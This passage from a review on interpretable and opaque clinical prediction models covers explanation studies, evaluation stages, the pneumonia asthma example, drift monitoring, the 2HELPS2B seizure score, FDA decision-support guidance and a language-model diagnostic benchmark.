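Explanations made after training have had similarly mixed results. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent when they saw the system's predictions and 88.5 percent when they also saw saliency maps. Only the gain from predictions was significant.

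*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers more kinds of clinical work and includes any method meant to explain a system's advice. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. Because the count combines different types of explanation, it cannot show whether built-in explanations work better. It also doesn't account for the size of the studies or of their effects.

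Explanations are a particular concern when the model's advice is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust an incorrect answer. Nicolson's team cites a study in which explanations of incorrect predictions led clinicians to choose worse treatments for depression. But *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found, in an experiment on radiology reports, that when both the person and the model had been wrong, seeing the model's explanation sometimes led the person to the right answer.

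### What could reconcile the results

How much users benefit depends largely on how their ability compares with the model's. The EEG readers started at 47 percent, so even imperfect advice could help them greatly. An expert has less to gain from advice and may already know what the explanation shows. Nicolson's team cites a study in which explanations could help non-specialists read X-rays but did not significantly help specialists. Expertise also offers some protection against bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label, members of the public were wrong on 75.5 percent of the questions, and tutors were still wrong on 66 percent. Among the dermatologists, however, years of experience did not predict who benefited from explanations.

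The form of the explanation probably matters too. The weights in the apartment experiments were the same for every apartment, so they couldn't show that a particular apartment was odd. A concept such as "striped chest" is easier to check, because the user can look at the bird and disagree. Prototypes can be harder to check. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, so a matching patch of an earlier scan gave them little to compare with their usual method.

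Showing users less information can also help. In the apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. In an earlier study, Chanda's group displayed every explanation, including low-confidence ones, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Their later system showed only the most confident explanation, but other changes, including a more accurate classifier, could also account for the later study's better result.

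Time pressure may explain why benefits in a study do not carry over to a ward. The EEG readers took seven seconds longer per sample when they had help, and the dermatologists could pause at will. Many of Bogani's participants never edited a concept, even though the most accurate participants could win a bonus. A clinician with a queue of patients may check even less, but these studies did not vary the time available.

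### A design that would separate the causes

A trial could isolate the effect of explanations by using one model and the same predictions throughout. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to work without help, with predictions alone, with predictions and the model's real explanations, or with predictions and explanations taken from other cases. If the mismatched explanations helped as much as the real ones, the benefit could not come from the case-specific information in the real explanations.

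Within each group, the researchers could randomly impose a time limit and ask half of the clinicians to answer before seeing the model's prediction. Recruiting both specialists and non-specialists would show whether expertise changes the effect. To test whether the form of the explanation matters, the trial would need more groups that see concepts, prototypes or saliency maps for the same predictions. A hospital choosing between two products would also want a group that uses the best available opaque model, because the choice affects the accuracy of the advice as well as its explanation.

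The trial has to include enough wrong advice to measure how often people catch errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 65 percent in the share of errors caught, it needs about 370 decisions on wrong advice in each group. Bogani's bird experiment had about 170. If the model is right 80 percent of the time and each clinician sees 100 cases, each group would need at least 19 clinicians, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Adding errors would reduce that number, but it would also make the model less accurate than the one clinicians would actually use, and they might learn to distrust it.

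## What tests come between a benchmark score and live use?

A trial in which clinicians act on a model's advice is expensive and can put patients at risk, so developers run cheaper tests first. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a typical order of tests for models that help choose heart drugs. The model is tested first on archived records, then on live cases in which nobody acts on its output, and finally through a randomised trial and surveillance. The table below adds a stress test.

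| Test | Procedure | A failure that the step before would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Score records set aside at random | The model has memorised its training records |
| Later period | Train on earlier years, test on later ones | A registry stops recording an input |
| External validation | Run the fixed model on other hospitals' records | The model depends on one hospital's habits |
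| Stress test | Delete or corrupt inputs on purpose | A blank field counts as a healthy reading |
| Silent trial | Run the model on live cases while nobody acts on it | The live data feed differs from the archive |
| Controlled trial | Randomly assign patients to care with or without the model | Acting on an accurate prediction harms patients |
| Monitoring | Keep measuring after launch | Patients or treatments change after the trial |

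### From archived records to live cases

A random hold-out mixes early and late records, so a model can be trained on records that are later than the ones it is tested on. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, measured the effect on six sources of medical data. For each date, they trained models on the records available by then and tested them on every later period. Models trained and tested on a random split mostly scored better than any model a hospital could have had at the time. For lung cancer, several models became much less accurate in 2003, when the American cancer registry withdrew a set of codes for the extent of the disease.

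One of the most widely used models in medicine did worse in external validation than its maker had reported. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and comes from Epic, which makes hospital record software. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent results for 922,754 patients and got 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Epic's second version trains on each hospital's own patients, but its AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hospitals therefore still need to test a model locally, even if its average performance elsewhere is good.

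Stress tests matter because datasets rarely include the reason a value is missing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an additive model trained on pneumonia records in which 91 percent of patients had a heart rate of 0. The zero meant that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. The team noticed the problem from the strange shape of the model's heart-rate curve, then found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered 80 for a healthy patient, the model would use a part of the curve with no data behind it. A hold-out set drawn from the same records has the same gap, so it could not reveal the problem.

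Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a failure that only live data exposed. Their neural network used kidney ultrasounds to predict which infants would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on a random hold-out to 0.50 in a silent trial on 523 kidneys, where it flagged every kidney as blocked. The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had problems on a different side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The drop came mostly from a difference in file format. The training images were JPEGs and the live images were PNGs, and saving the live images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85.

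Silent trials also show how much work a model would create. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits. At one threshold it flagged 82 percent of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to assess 8.7 flagged patients for each case found. Its AUC was 0.89 overall and 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent skill therefore depended on what doctors were already doing.

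A silent trial cannot show whether earlier warnings help patients, because nobody receives the warnings. *AI as an intervention* therefore argues that developers should treat a model like any other treatment and measure its effect on patients' health, ideally in a randomised trial.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of a flaw that most of these tests would miss comes from a multi-institution project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate system that learned readable rules had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

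The rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma field, but they could not find out which other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that people could see and change.

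Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It had 46 curves for single inputs and ten heat maps for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, so the readable model was no less accurate here. The asthma plot again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can delete or redraw such a term. Training centres every term on zero, so deleting one leaves the average log-odds on the training data unchanged.

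Suppose a patient's other terms and the baseline add up to −2.0, and the hospital admits anyone with a risk above 10 percent. The values for asthma are invented:

| Asthma term | Log-odds | Risk of death | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.4 | −2.4 | 8.3% | Send home |
| Deleted, 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% | Admit |
| Redrawn, +0.4 | −1.6 | 16.8% | Admit |

The original asthma term would have passed tests on a random hold-out, on data from a later period and in a silent trial, because doctors in all three still send asthmatics to intensive care. Correcting the term would even have lowered the measured accuracy. Researchers could find the flaw only by reading the model, or by acting on its predictions and tracking which patients die.

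Reading the model also uncovered patterns the first project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients seek care sooner and receive more of it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's later account, the rule-learning system had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had known to look for an effect there.

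Experts notice a curve only when it contradicts something they already know, so they will miss a wrong curve that looks plausible. If they redraw the curve for asthma, the data don't show what the right value is, because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Other inputs can also carry the same pattern, such as wheezing, which is common in asthma and is included in the pneumonia records. Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether a jump in risk at age 67 reflected retirement, a change of insurance, another input or chance. They also trained a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and examined its predictions for three patients instead of trying to read the whole model.

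### Do simpler models hold up better when conditions change?

*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) argues that in medicine, finance and policy, where the rules change over time, a flexible model uses its extra capacity to learn patterns that won't last. A simple model cannot represent those patterns, so it doesn't come to depend on them. Lukas scores a field on five questions, including whether its relationships are stable and whether it has enough data, and uses the total to predict whether simple or complex models will do better. The prediction agreed with published results in 13 of 15 fields.

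The way Lukas picks winners weakens this evidence. In the fields with changing rules, a model can win by losing less accuracy, even if the other model is still more accurate. These are Lukas's AUCs for predicting deaths in intensive care:

| Model | 2008–2014 (training period) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, nine inputs chosen by experts | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
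| Neural network, all numerical inputs | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

Lukas counts this in favor of logistic regression, although the network did better in every period. The network's 0.954 seems to come from the records it trained on, so the drop includes ordinary overfitting that a random hold-out would have revealed. The two models also had different inputs. When Zhou and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same inputs from an overlapping version of this database, logistic regression was more accurate from the start.

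Lukas's loan data offer better support. The models were trained on loans issued in 2011 and 2012 and tested on loans from 2015 and 2016. A transformer's AUC fell from 0.720 to 0.681, while the AUC of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020 to at least 0.694. Gradient boosting's AUC fell by only 0.020, and Lukas describes its starting AUC as similar to the transformer's, so it may have matched the regression.

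Another of the 15 cases, Epic's sepsis model, points the other way. Lukas lists it as a complex model that performed worse than a simple checklist. But Dutta and colleagues describe the first version, which did badly in independent tests, as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, which is about as simple as a statistical model gets.

Zhou's team made the most direct comparison under real change. Boosted trees and neural networks started ahead of logistic regression on colon cancer, lung cancer and national Covid-19 data, but logistic regression overtook them once the models were about four years old for the cancers and seven months old for Covid-19. On breast cancer and liver transplants, boosted trees stayed ahead of logistic regression throughout. In the sharp drop of 2003, the choice of training data mattered more than the simplicity of the model. Logistic regression dropped too,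 because the models relied on codes that had disappeared. Models trained on the registry's full history avoided the drop seen in those trained only on recent years, because they had also learned to predict without the codes.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks with real distribution shifts. Models that were more accurate before a shift also tended to be more accurate after it, and no specialised method consistently beat boosted trees and plain neural networks. The best boosted-tree model lost 1 percentage point of accuracy when predicting incomes in a new region, 6 points when predicting deaths in intensive care among patients with a different type of insurance, and 34 points when predicting pupils' answers at new schools. The study included no linear or additive models, so it doesn't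 show whether they are more robust.

For additive models, the best evidence comes from tests on artificial gaps in the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed a connected region of the input space from the training data and tested on that region. They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. They excluded 13 datasets on which neither their additive model nor LightGBM achieved an R² above 0 in the missing region. Across the remaining 22, the additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's. Two datasets account for much of this difference, and the median advantage was 0.12. LightGBM held up better on four datasets. The additive model uses every pair of inputs, so a model with 20 inputs would require a reader to inspect 190 heat maps, one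 for each pair.

Smooth curves may therefore help when a model receives unfamiliar combinations of inputs. But the experiment kept the relationship between inputs and outcomes fixed, and a smooth curve does not help if a new treatment changes that relationship. Simplicity does make the failure easier to diagnose once a model is running.

### Monitoring a model in use

A model is calibrated if about 10 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent go on to have the outcome. To measure this, analysts group patients into bands by predicted risk and calculate

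calibration error = Σ (share of patients in band) × |observed rate − average predicted risk|.

Suppose 800 patients have a predicted risk of 5 percent and 7.5 percent of them fall ill, while 200 have a predicted risk of 30 percent and 30 percent fall ill. The error is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.02. A small error can mislead when the outcome is rare. In the silent trial of the sepsis model, the error was 0.05 under the definition with the best result. Only 2.9 percent of visits involved sepsis, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had an error of 0.029.

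Calibration also requires outcomes, and for five-year survival they arrive years too late. Two other measures need only the inputs. The population stability index compares the share of cases in each band of an input during training, eᵦ, with the share now, aᵦ:

PSI = Σ (aᵦ − eᵦ) × ln(aᵦ / eᵦ).

By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are minor and values above 0.25 call for investigation. The index ignores the model, so it treats a change in an irrelevant input like a change in an important one. An additive model offers a more relevant measure, the drift of each term:

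drift of term j = Σ (aᵦ − eᵦ) × fⱼ(b),

where fⱼ(b) is the height of the curve in band b. It gives the change in the average log-odds that comes from that input. Here is an invented model with two inputs, age and blood urea:

| Band | Share in training | Share now | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | −0.3 |
| 50 to 69 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 70 and over | 30% | 40% | +0.3 |
| Urea not measured | 80% | 98% | −0.1 |
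| Urea measured | 20% | 2% | +0.4 |

Age has a PSI of 0.07 and a drift of +0.06, while urea has a PSI of 0.45 and a drift of −0.09. The drifts nearly cancel, so the average log-odds falls by only 0.03 and a chart of average predictions would look normal. But the patients are older, and a fault has probably cut off the laboratory results. For the 18 percent of patients whose urea result is missing, the log-odds is 0.5 too low, which cuts their predicted odds by about 40 percent.

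Averages can also hide opposite changes within one term, for example if the youngest and oldest groups both grow. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) therefore uses the whole distribution of each input's contributions. For a decision tree, *ShapShift* (2026) traces a change in average predictions to the tree's conditions, for example to more people meeting the condition "over 60". The explanation is exact for a single small tree and approximate for forests and neural networks, where it leaves less than 6 percent of the change unexplained on average.

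None of these input-based measures can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If a new drug halves deaths among the elderly, the patients' ages and the age curve stay the same, and only the outcomes show that the curve is now wrong. Overall figures can miss such changes too. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, tested 1,010 prediction tasks for changes between 2015 and 2020. They found a shift across the whole population in 9.7 percent of the tasks and a shift in at least one subgroup in 93 percent.

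Hospitals get little guidance on what to do with such numbers. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but poorly specify what to measure, which thresholds should trigger action and how often to check.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm signals that two datasets differ but often doesn't show how. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) offers several tools for describing the difference in terms a person can check. One compares how much each input matters in each dataset, averaging its importance over the Rashomon set of decision trees. It then finds the records whose removal would bring the two datasets closest together.

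The team tried this on home equity loans, comparing borrowers whose score from an outside agency was above 70 with those at 70 or below. Fifty records, about 1 percent of the higher-scoring group, accounted for much of the difference. These borrowers had long credit histories and almost no late payments, yet 44 of the 50 had defaulted, compared with about a quarter of the whole group. A lender could check those 50 files for recording errors or a cause missing from the data.

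Another tool, for images and signals, assigns each record to its closest prototype and counts the records assigned to each prototype in each dataset. If a prototype is the closest one for 12 percent of a new hospital's scans but 3 percent of the training scans, a radiologist can look at the prototype and may recognise a different machine or a different kind of patient.

### Repairing, updating and replacing a model

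The right repair depends on the cause. If the data feed is broken, as it was with the kidney images, the team should fix the feed and leave the model alone. If risks have risen or fallen across the board but the model still ranks patients well, recalibration is enough:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

With b at 1 and a at 0.46, a predicted risk of 10 percent becomes 15 percent. Recalibration with a positive b keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot raise an AUC that has fallen. If the ranking has worsened or one curve no longer matches the outcomes, the team has to refit the model.

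Developers who refit a model must choose how much history to use. Zhou's team compared training on all earlier records with training on the last four periods. The full history was generally more reliable as models aged, but recent records worked better for Covid-19, where conditions changed quickly and data were plentiful. Changes in record-keeping do less harm to a model if its inputs represent clinical concepts. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) used experts' knowledge to group old and new variables by meaning after a hospital replaced its record system and every measurement got a new variable name.

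Refitting the model can also recreate the asthma problem. If doctors intensively treat the patients the model rates as high-risk, more of those patients survive. A new model trained on those outcomes may then learn that their risk factors are harmless.

Even a successful refit can invalidate what users have learned. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing an input changes the curves of correlated inputs. Suppose diabetes used to add 0.5 to the log-odds, and the new model also counts prescriptions. Diabetes might now add 0.2 and the prescriptions of a typical diabetic 0.3. That patient's score is unchanged, but a nurse who remembers "diabetes adds 0.5" will misjudge a diabetic with few prescriptions. Developers can show users the old and new curves together, or keep the familiar curves fixed and fit only the new input's curve, which may reduce accuracy. Recalibration with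 b at 1 avoids the problem because it changes only the baseline.

A team that has kept the Rashomon set of near-optimal models can sometimes replace a faulty model without retraining, by choosing the most accurate stored model that doesn't use the suspect input. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (Donnelly, 2026), a Duke University dissertation, extends this idea to prototype networks. Its method builds a large set of accurate image classifiers and lets users remove reasoning they object to, such as reliance on a confounding feature, without losing accuracy.

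Replacing a model with a stored one works only if some accurate stored model doesn't use the faulty input. The stored models are all near-optimal on the old data, so they may all be out of date if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. A replacement that doesn't use the asthma field may still use wheezing, so experts have to read the model and run it silently on live cases before anyone relies on it.

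## What has happened when interpretable models were used in medicine?

Clinical papers document one interpretable model, a seizure score called 2HELPS2B, from its training data to its use on hospital wards. Critically ill patients can have seizures that have no outward signs and show up only on an EEG. Continuous EEG monitoring is expensive and needs specialists to read it, so hospitals have to decide whom to monitor and for how long. The score estimates a patient's seizure risk, which hospitals can use to make that decision.

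### Building the seizure score

*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three American hospitals. A press account, Research Triangle's *Duke researchers help create machine learning scorecard for seizures that's saving lives*, gives the number of patients as nearly 5,500, which is closer to the number of recordings. Each recording lasted more than six hours, and 719 of them captured a seizure. Trained reviewers had described the recordings in standardised terms, so the model uses their written findings rather than the raw voltages.

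Doctors already used points tables for other risks, such as stroke. Experts wrote some by hand, and statisticians made others by rounding the weights of a regression. Struck's team compared a modern version of the second approach with RiskSLIM, which searches directly for the best whole-number points. Both could use at most six inputs. On held-out records they ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.821 for the regression and 0.819 for RiskSLIM. But the regression's calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk, was 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for RiskSLIM. A score with an error of nine points can't reliably distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 12 percent one. But the team had picked the regression's settings to maximise AUC, so recalibrating it might have narrowed the difference.

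The same study measured what the simple format costs. A regression with no limit on inputs and no rounding used 21 variables and reached an AUC of 0.837, with a calibration error of 2.0 points. Doctors therefore gave up 0.018 of AUC for a table they can remember from its name:

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
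| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or separate discharges on each side | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, meaning extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure, including a recent suspected one | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic bursts that may be short seizures | 2 |

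The published risks fit the formula

log-odds of a seizure = total points − 3.

For example, a patient with a brain haemorrhage whose right arm twitched rhythmically before the EEG recording gets 1 point, because the twitching counts as a suspected seizure. If the EEG shows nothing abnormal, the log-odds are −2 and the risk is 12 percent. Repeating discharges on one side of the brain would raise the total to 2 and the risk to 27 percent. If those discharges came three times a second, the total would be 3 and the risk 50 percent. A doctor who later learns that the twitching was only shivering can subtract a point and look up the new risk.

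### External validation

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the unchanged score on the records of 2,111 other patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium. One centre, Emory University, had also supplied data for the original model, and several of the original researchers took part. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0 points, below the limit of 5 that the team had set for clinical use.

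| Total | Predicted risk | Observed, original data | Observed, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or more | 84% or more | 93% |

The score holds up well, although it understates the risk at 2 points in both sets of patients.

A hospital that wants to save monitoring time needs the score early, so the team recalculated it from the first hour of each recording, excluding patients who had had a seizure by then. The calibration error was 4.2 points. Two of the centres had recorded the minute when each patient's first seizure began. From those times, the team worked out how long monitoring must last to bring the chance of missing a seizure in the next three days below 5 percent. The resulting rule is to monitor for one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score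 of 1, and at least 24 hours for anything higher.

Those durations depend heavily on the 5 percent threshold. A hospital willing to miss only 2 percent would need 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours. The team derived the rule from patients whose doctors had ordered at least 12 hours of EEG, and counted any finding missing from a patient's report as absent. It excluded patients monitored to predict recovery after cardiac arrest. It also advises keeping sedation to a minimum during the first hour.

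### What hospitals reported

The most widely repeated results come from the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital. Research Triangle reports that after a year of use, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6 percent, which let the hospitals monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million. It gives no study design or comparison group. The "nearly three times" may have been calculated from the reduction in time rather than counted, since a 63.6 percent cut in time per patient would make it possible to monitor about 2.7 times as many patients (1 / 0.364) in the same total time. Research Triangle's figure of $54 million a year for the whole country is a projection.

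*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a clinical paper from Texas, gives a more modest picture. It describes a before-and-after study at three hospitals, with no control group. From January 2025, specialists reading an EEG could add a standard text to their report giving the score, the risk and the recommended duration. The study compared patients from the two months before this change with patients from the four months after, leaving out those who had seizures during monitoring.

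| Score | Average monitoring before | Average after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

The team aimed for a 30 percent reduction and reports 22.5 percent. The reported figure matches the drop from December, the last month before the change, to February. Across all the patients in the table, the average fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15 percent. The later patients had higher scores, and adjusting for this raises the reduction to about 19 percent. If doctors had followed the recommendations exactly, the later average would have been 14.8 hours.

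Valaparla and colleagues offer some reasons why doctors kept monitoring for longer. Most of the low-risk patients who had more than 24 hours of EEG were in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, where doctors may have wanted the recording to judge the chance of recovery, which the score does not predict. Doctors also tended to keep monitoring heavily sedated patients. The number of patients monitored for more than 24 hours fell from 12 in January to none in April.

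None of the 101 patients with scores of 0 to 2 had a seizure, which the team presents as evidence of safety. But the score's risk table implies about 17 seizures in such a group, mostly among the 38 patients who scored 2. The 18 patients excluded because of seizures do not explain the gap, because they had all scored above 2. Either the hospitals' patients or the way staff scored them probably differed from the validation study. Shorter monitoring also gives staff less chance to detect a silent seizure, so the absence of recorded seizures afterwards is weak evidence that none occurred.

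Another before-and-after study, *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, covered 235 intensive care patients. The hospital had the doctor in charge and the EEG specialist discuss the score every day. Monitoring became shorter in every risk group, and significantly so in the lowest, which included 57 percent of the patients.

These studies measured hours of EEG rather than patient outcomes. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* summarises the best evidence on outcomes, a randomised trial of monitoring itself, without the score. Swiss researchers assigned 364 patients to either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG found more seizures and related abnormalities, but about as many patients died within six months in both groups. This result counts against the claim that monitoring more patients saves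 lives. It also makes shorter monitoring look less dangerous, which supports using the score to save money and free up equipment.

### Other scores, including one that failed

An interpretable score can still perform poorly in new patient populations. Doctors calculate the SEIZURE score when they admit someone with suspected encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and again when they know the probable cause. Its developers fitted it by logistic regression, and *Acute seizure risk in patients with encephalitis* reports 69 percent accuracy in internal tests. In *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score*, the admission version had an AUC of only 0.62 among European patients, and adding the cause raised it to 0.67. Epic's first sepsis model also performed poorly when tested on new patient populations.

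2HELPS2B probably did better because of its inputs. Five of its six findings come from the EEG and are closely related to the event it predicts, and EEG readers share a vocabulary for describing them. The SEIZURE score relies on what a doctor knows at admission, such as the patient's level of consciousness, which many things can affect.

Most newer scores have not yet been tested this way. *Prognostic assessment of comatose patients after cardiac arrest* presents a simplified EEG score with AUCs above 0.88 in each of three time windows, but all of its patients came from one hospital, the data were retrospective and some recordings were missing. Its developers have set up a website where other hospitals can test the score on their own data. Other researchers are trying 2HELPS2B on new tasks. One retrospective study, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*,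 relates it to waking up and to death in hospital. Struck's team fitted the points to predict seizures, so each new use needs its own validation.

Even a validated points table, which costs nothing to run, needs EEG findings that can be difficult and expensive to obtain. Someone has to record the EEG and describe it in the standard vocabulary, for which Struck and colleagues recommend a training module. In the Texas study, one community hospital had three EEG machines and the other had two. Headsets that staff can fit quickly may help, but Chuang, a neurologist, points out that the disposable devices are expensive and may not fit a patient who has just had skull surgery.

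### What the FDA asks of decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted part of the software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its latest guidance, explains how the agency applies the exemption. As the training organisation CITI Program summarises the law, the software must meet four conditions:

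1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns in signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts about the patient or published guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional review the basis of the advice independently, so that they do not rely on it primarily.

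Software that fails any condition is a device under FDA regulation, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A company can still sell it but must meet the rules for devices.

The fourth condition appears to favour interpretable models. Suppose two programs calculate seizure risk from the same six findings, one with a points table and the other with a neural network. A doctor can redo the first calculation on paper and see which findings matter. The company with the neural network could still disclose everything the FDA recommends, which according to the law firm Frier Levitt means the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. That account describes the model in general but doesn't explain why a particular patient's risk is 27 percent. The company with the points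 table can therefore show more easily that it meets the condition, although nothing on the list requires an interpretable model.

In practice the first condition may matter more, and it does not depend on interpretability. The prototype networks for mammograms and EEGs analyse images and signals, so they are devices no matter how clearly they show their evidence. A program that adds up 2HELPS2B points from a specialist's written findings would probably meet the first condition, but it would not if it detected the discharges itself.

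The FDA issued guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a new version on January 29, according to Innolitics' transcript, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance made two changes that affect a tool of this kind. One concerns exempt software, which previously had to offer a list of options. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A program could then display "monitor for 12 hours" without alternatives.

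The other change concerns urgent decisions, which the FDA used to discuss under the third condition and now treats mainly under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's approach has not changed in substance and that it still has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the old wording remains in at least one place, and that the FDA will also consider how far the software automates the decision. Even a five-line points table could therefore lose the exemption if doctors use it in an emergency.

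So the rules give interpretable models a modest advantage, but only for software that works from recorded facts and advises professionals who have time to think. The exemption also creates a risk for patients. The FDA does not regulate exempt software as a device, so a hospital could adopt a readable score as weak as the encephalitis one without the agency having checked its accuracy.

### The case for an opaque diagnostician

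The strongest recent evidence for opaque systems comes from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which coordinates language models to diagnose patients step by step. Microsoft AI announced new results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) on October 22, the day the study appeared in *Science*.

The benchmark is older. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals each finding on request. The test therefore covers the choice of what to find out, which a multiple-choice exam leaves out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*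 (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A version tuned to save money was right on 81 percent of the complex cases, at less than half the estimated testing cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

On the complex cases, MAI-DxO made 47 more correct diagnoses per hundred than physicians who could look things up. By comparison, the seizure score's simple format lowered its AUC by 0.018. A points table could not attempt the complex cases, because it has fixed inputs and estimates one risk, while a diagnostician has to choose among thousands of diseases. Rudin's advice to use the interpretable model therefore can't be followed here unless someone first divides the problem into narrow questions.

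Doctors can also check many diagnoses without understanding how the system reached them. If MAI-DxO suggests a rare infection, a laboratory can test for the organism. Doctors can't check a single patient's risk estimate this way. If a patient with an estimated 12 percent risk of seizure doesn't have one, the estimate could still be right or wrong. Interpretability is therefore more valuable for risk scores than for diagnoses that a test can confirm. This argument is weaker when the test is dangerous or slow, or when treatment has to start before the diagnosis can be confirmed.

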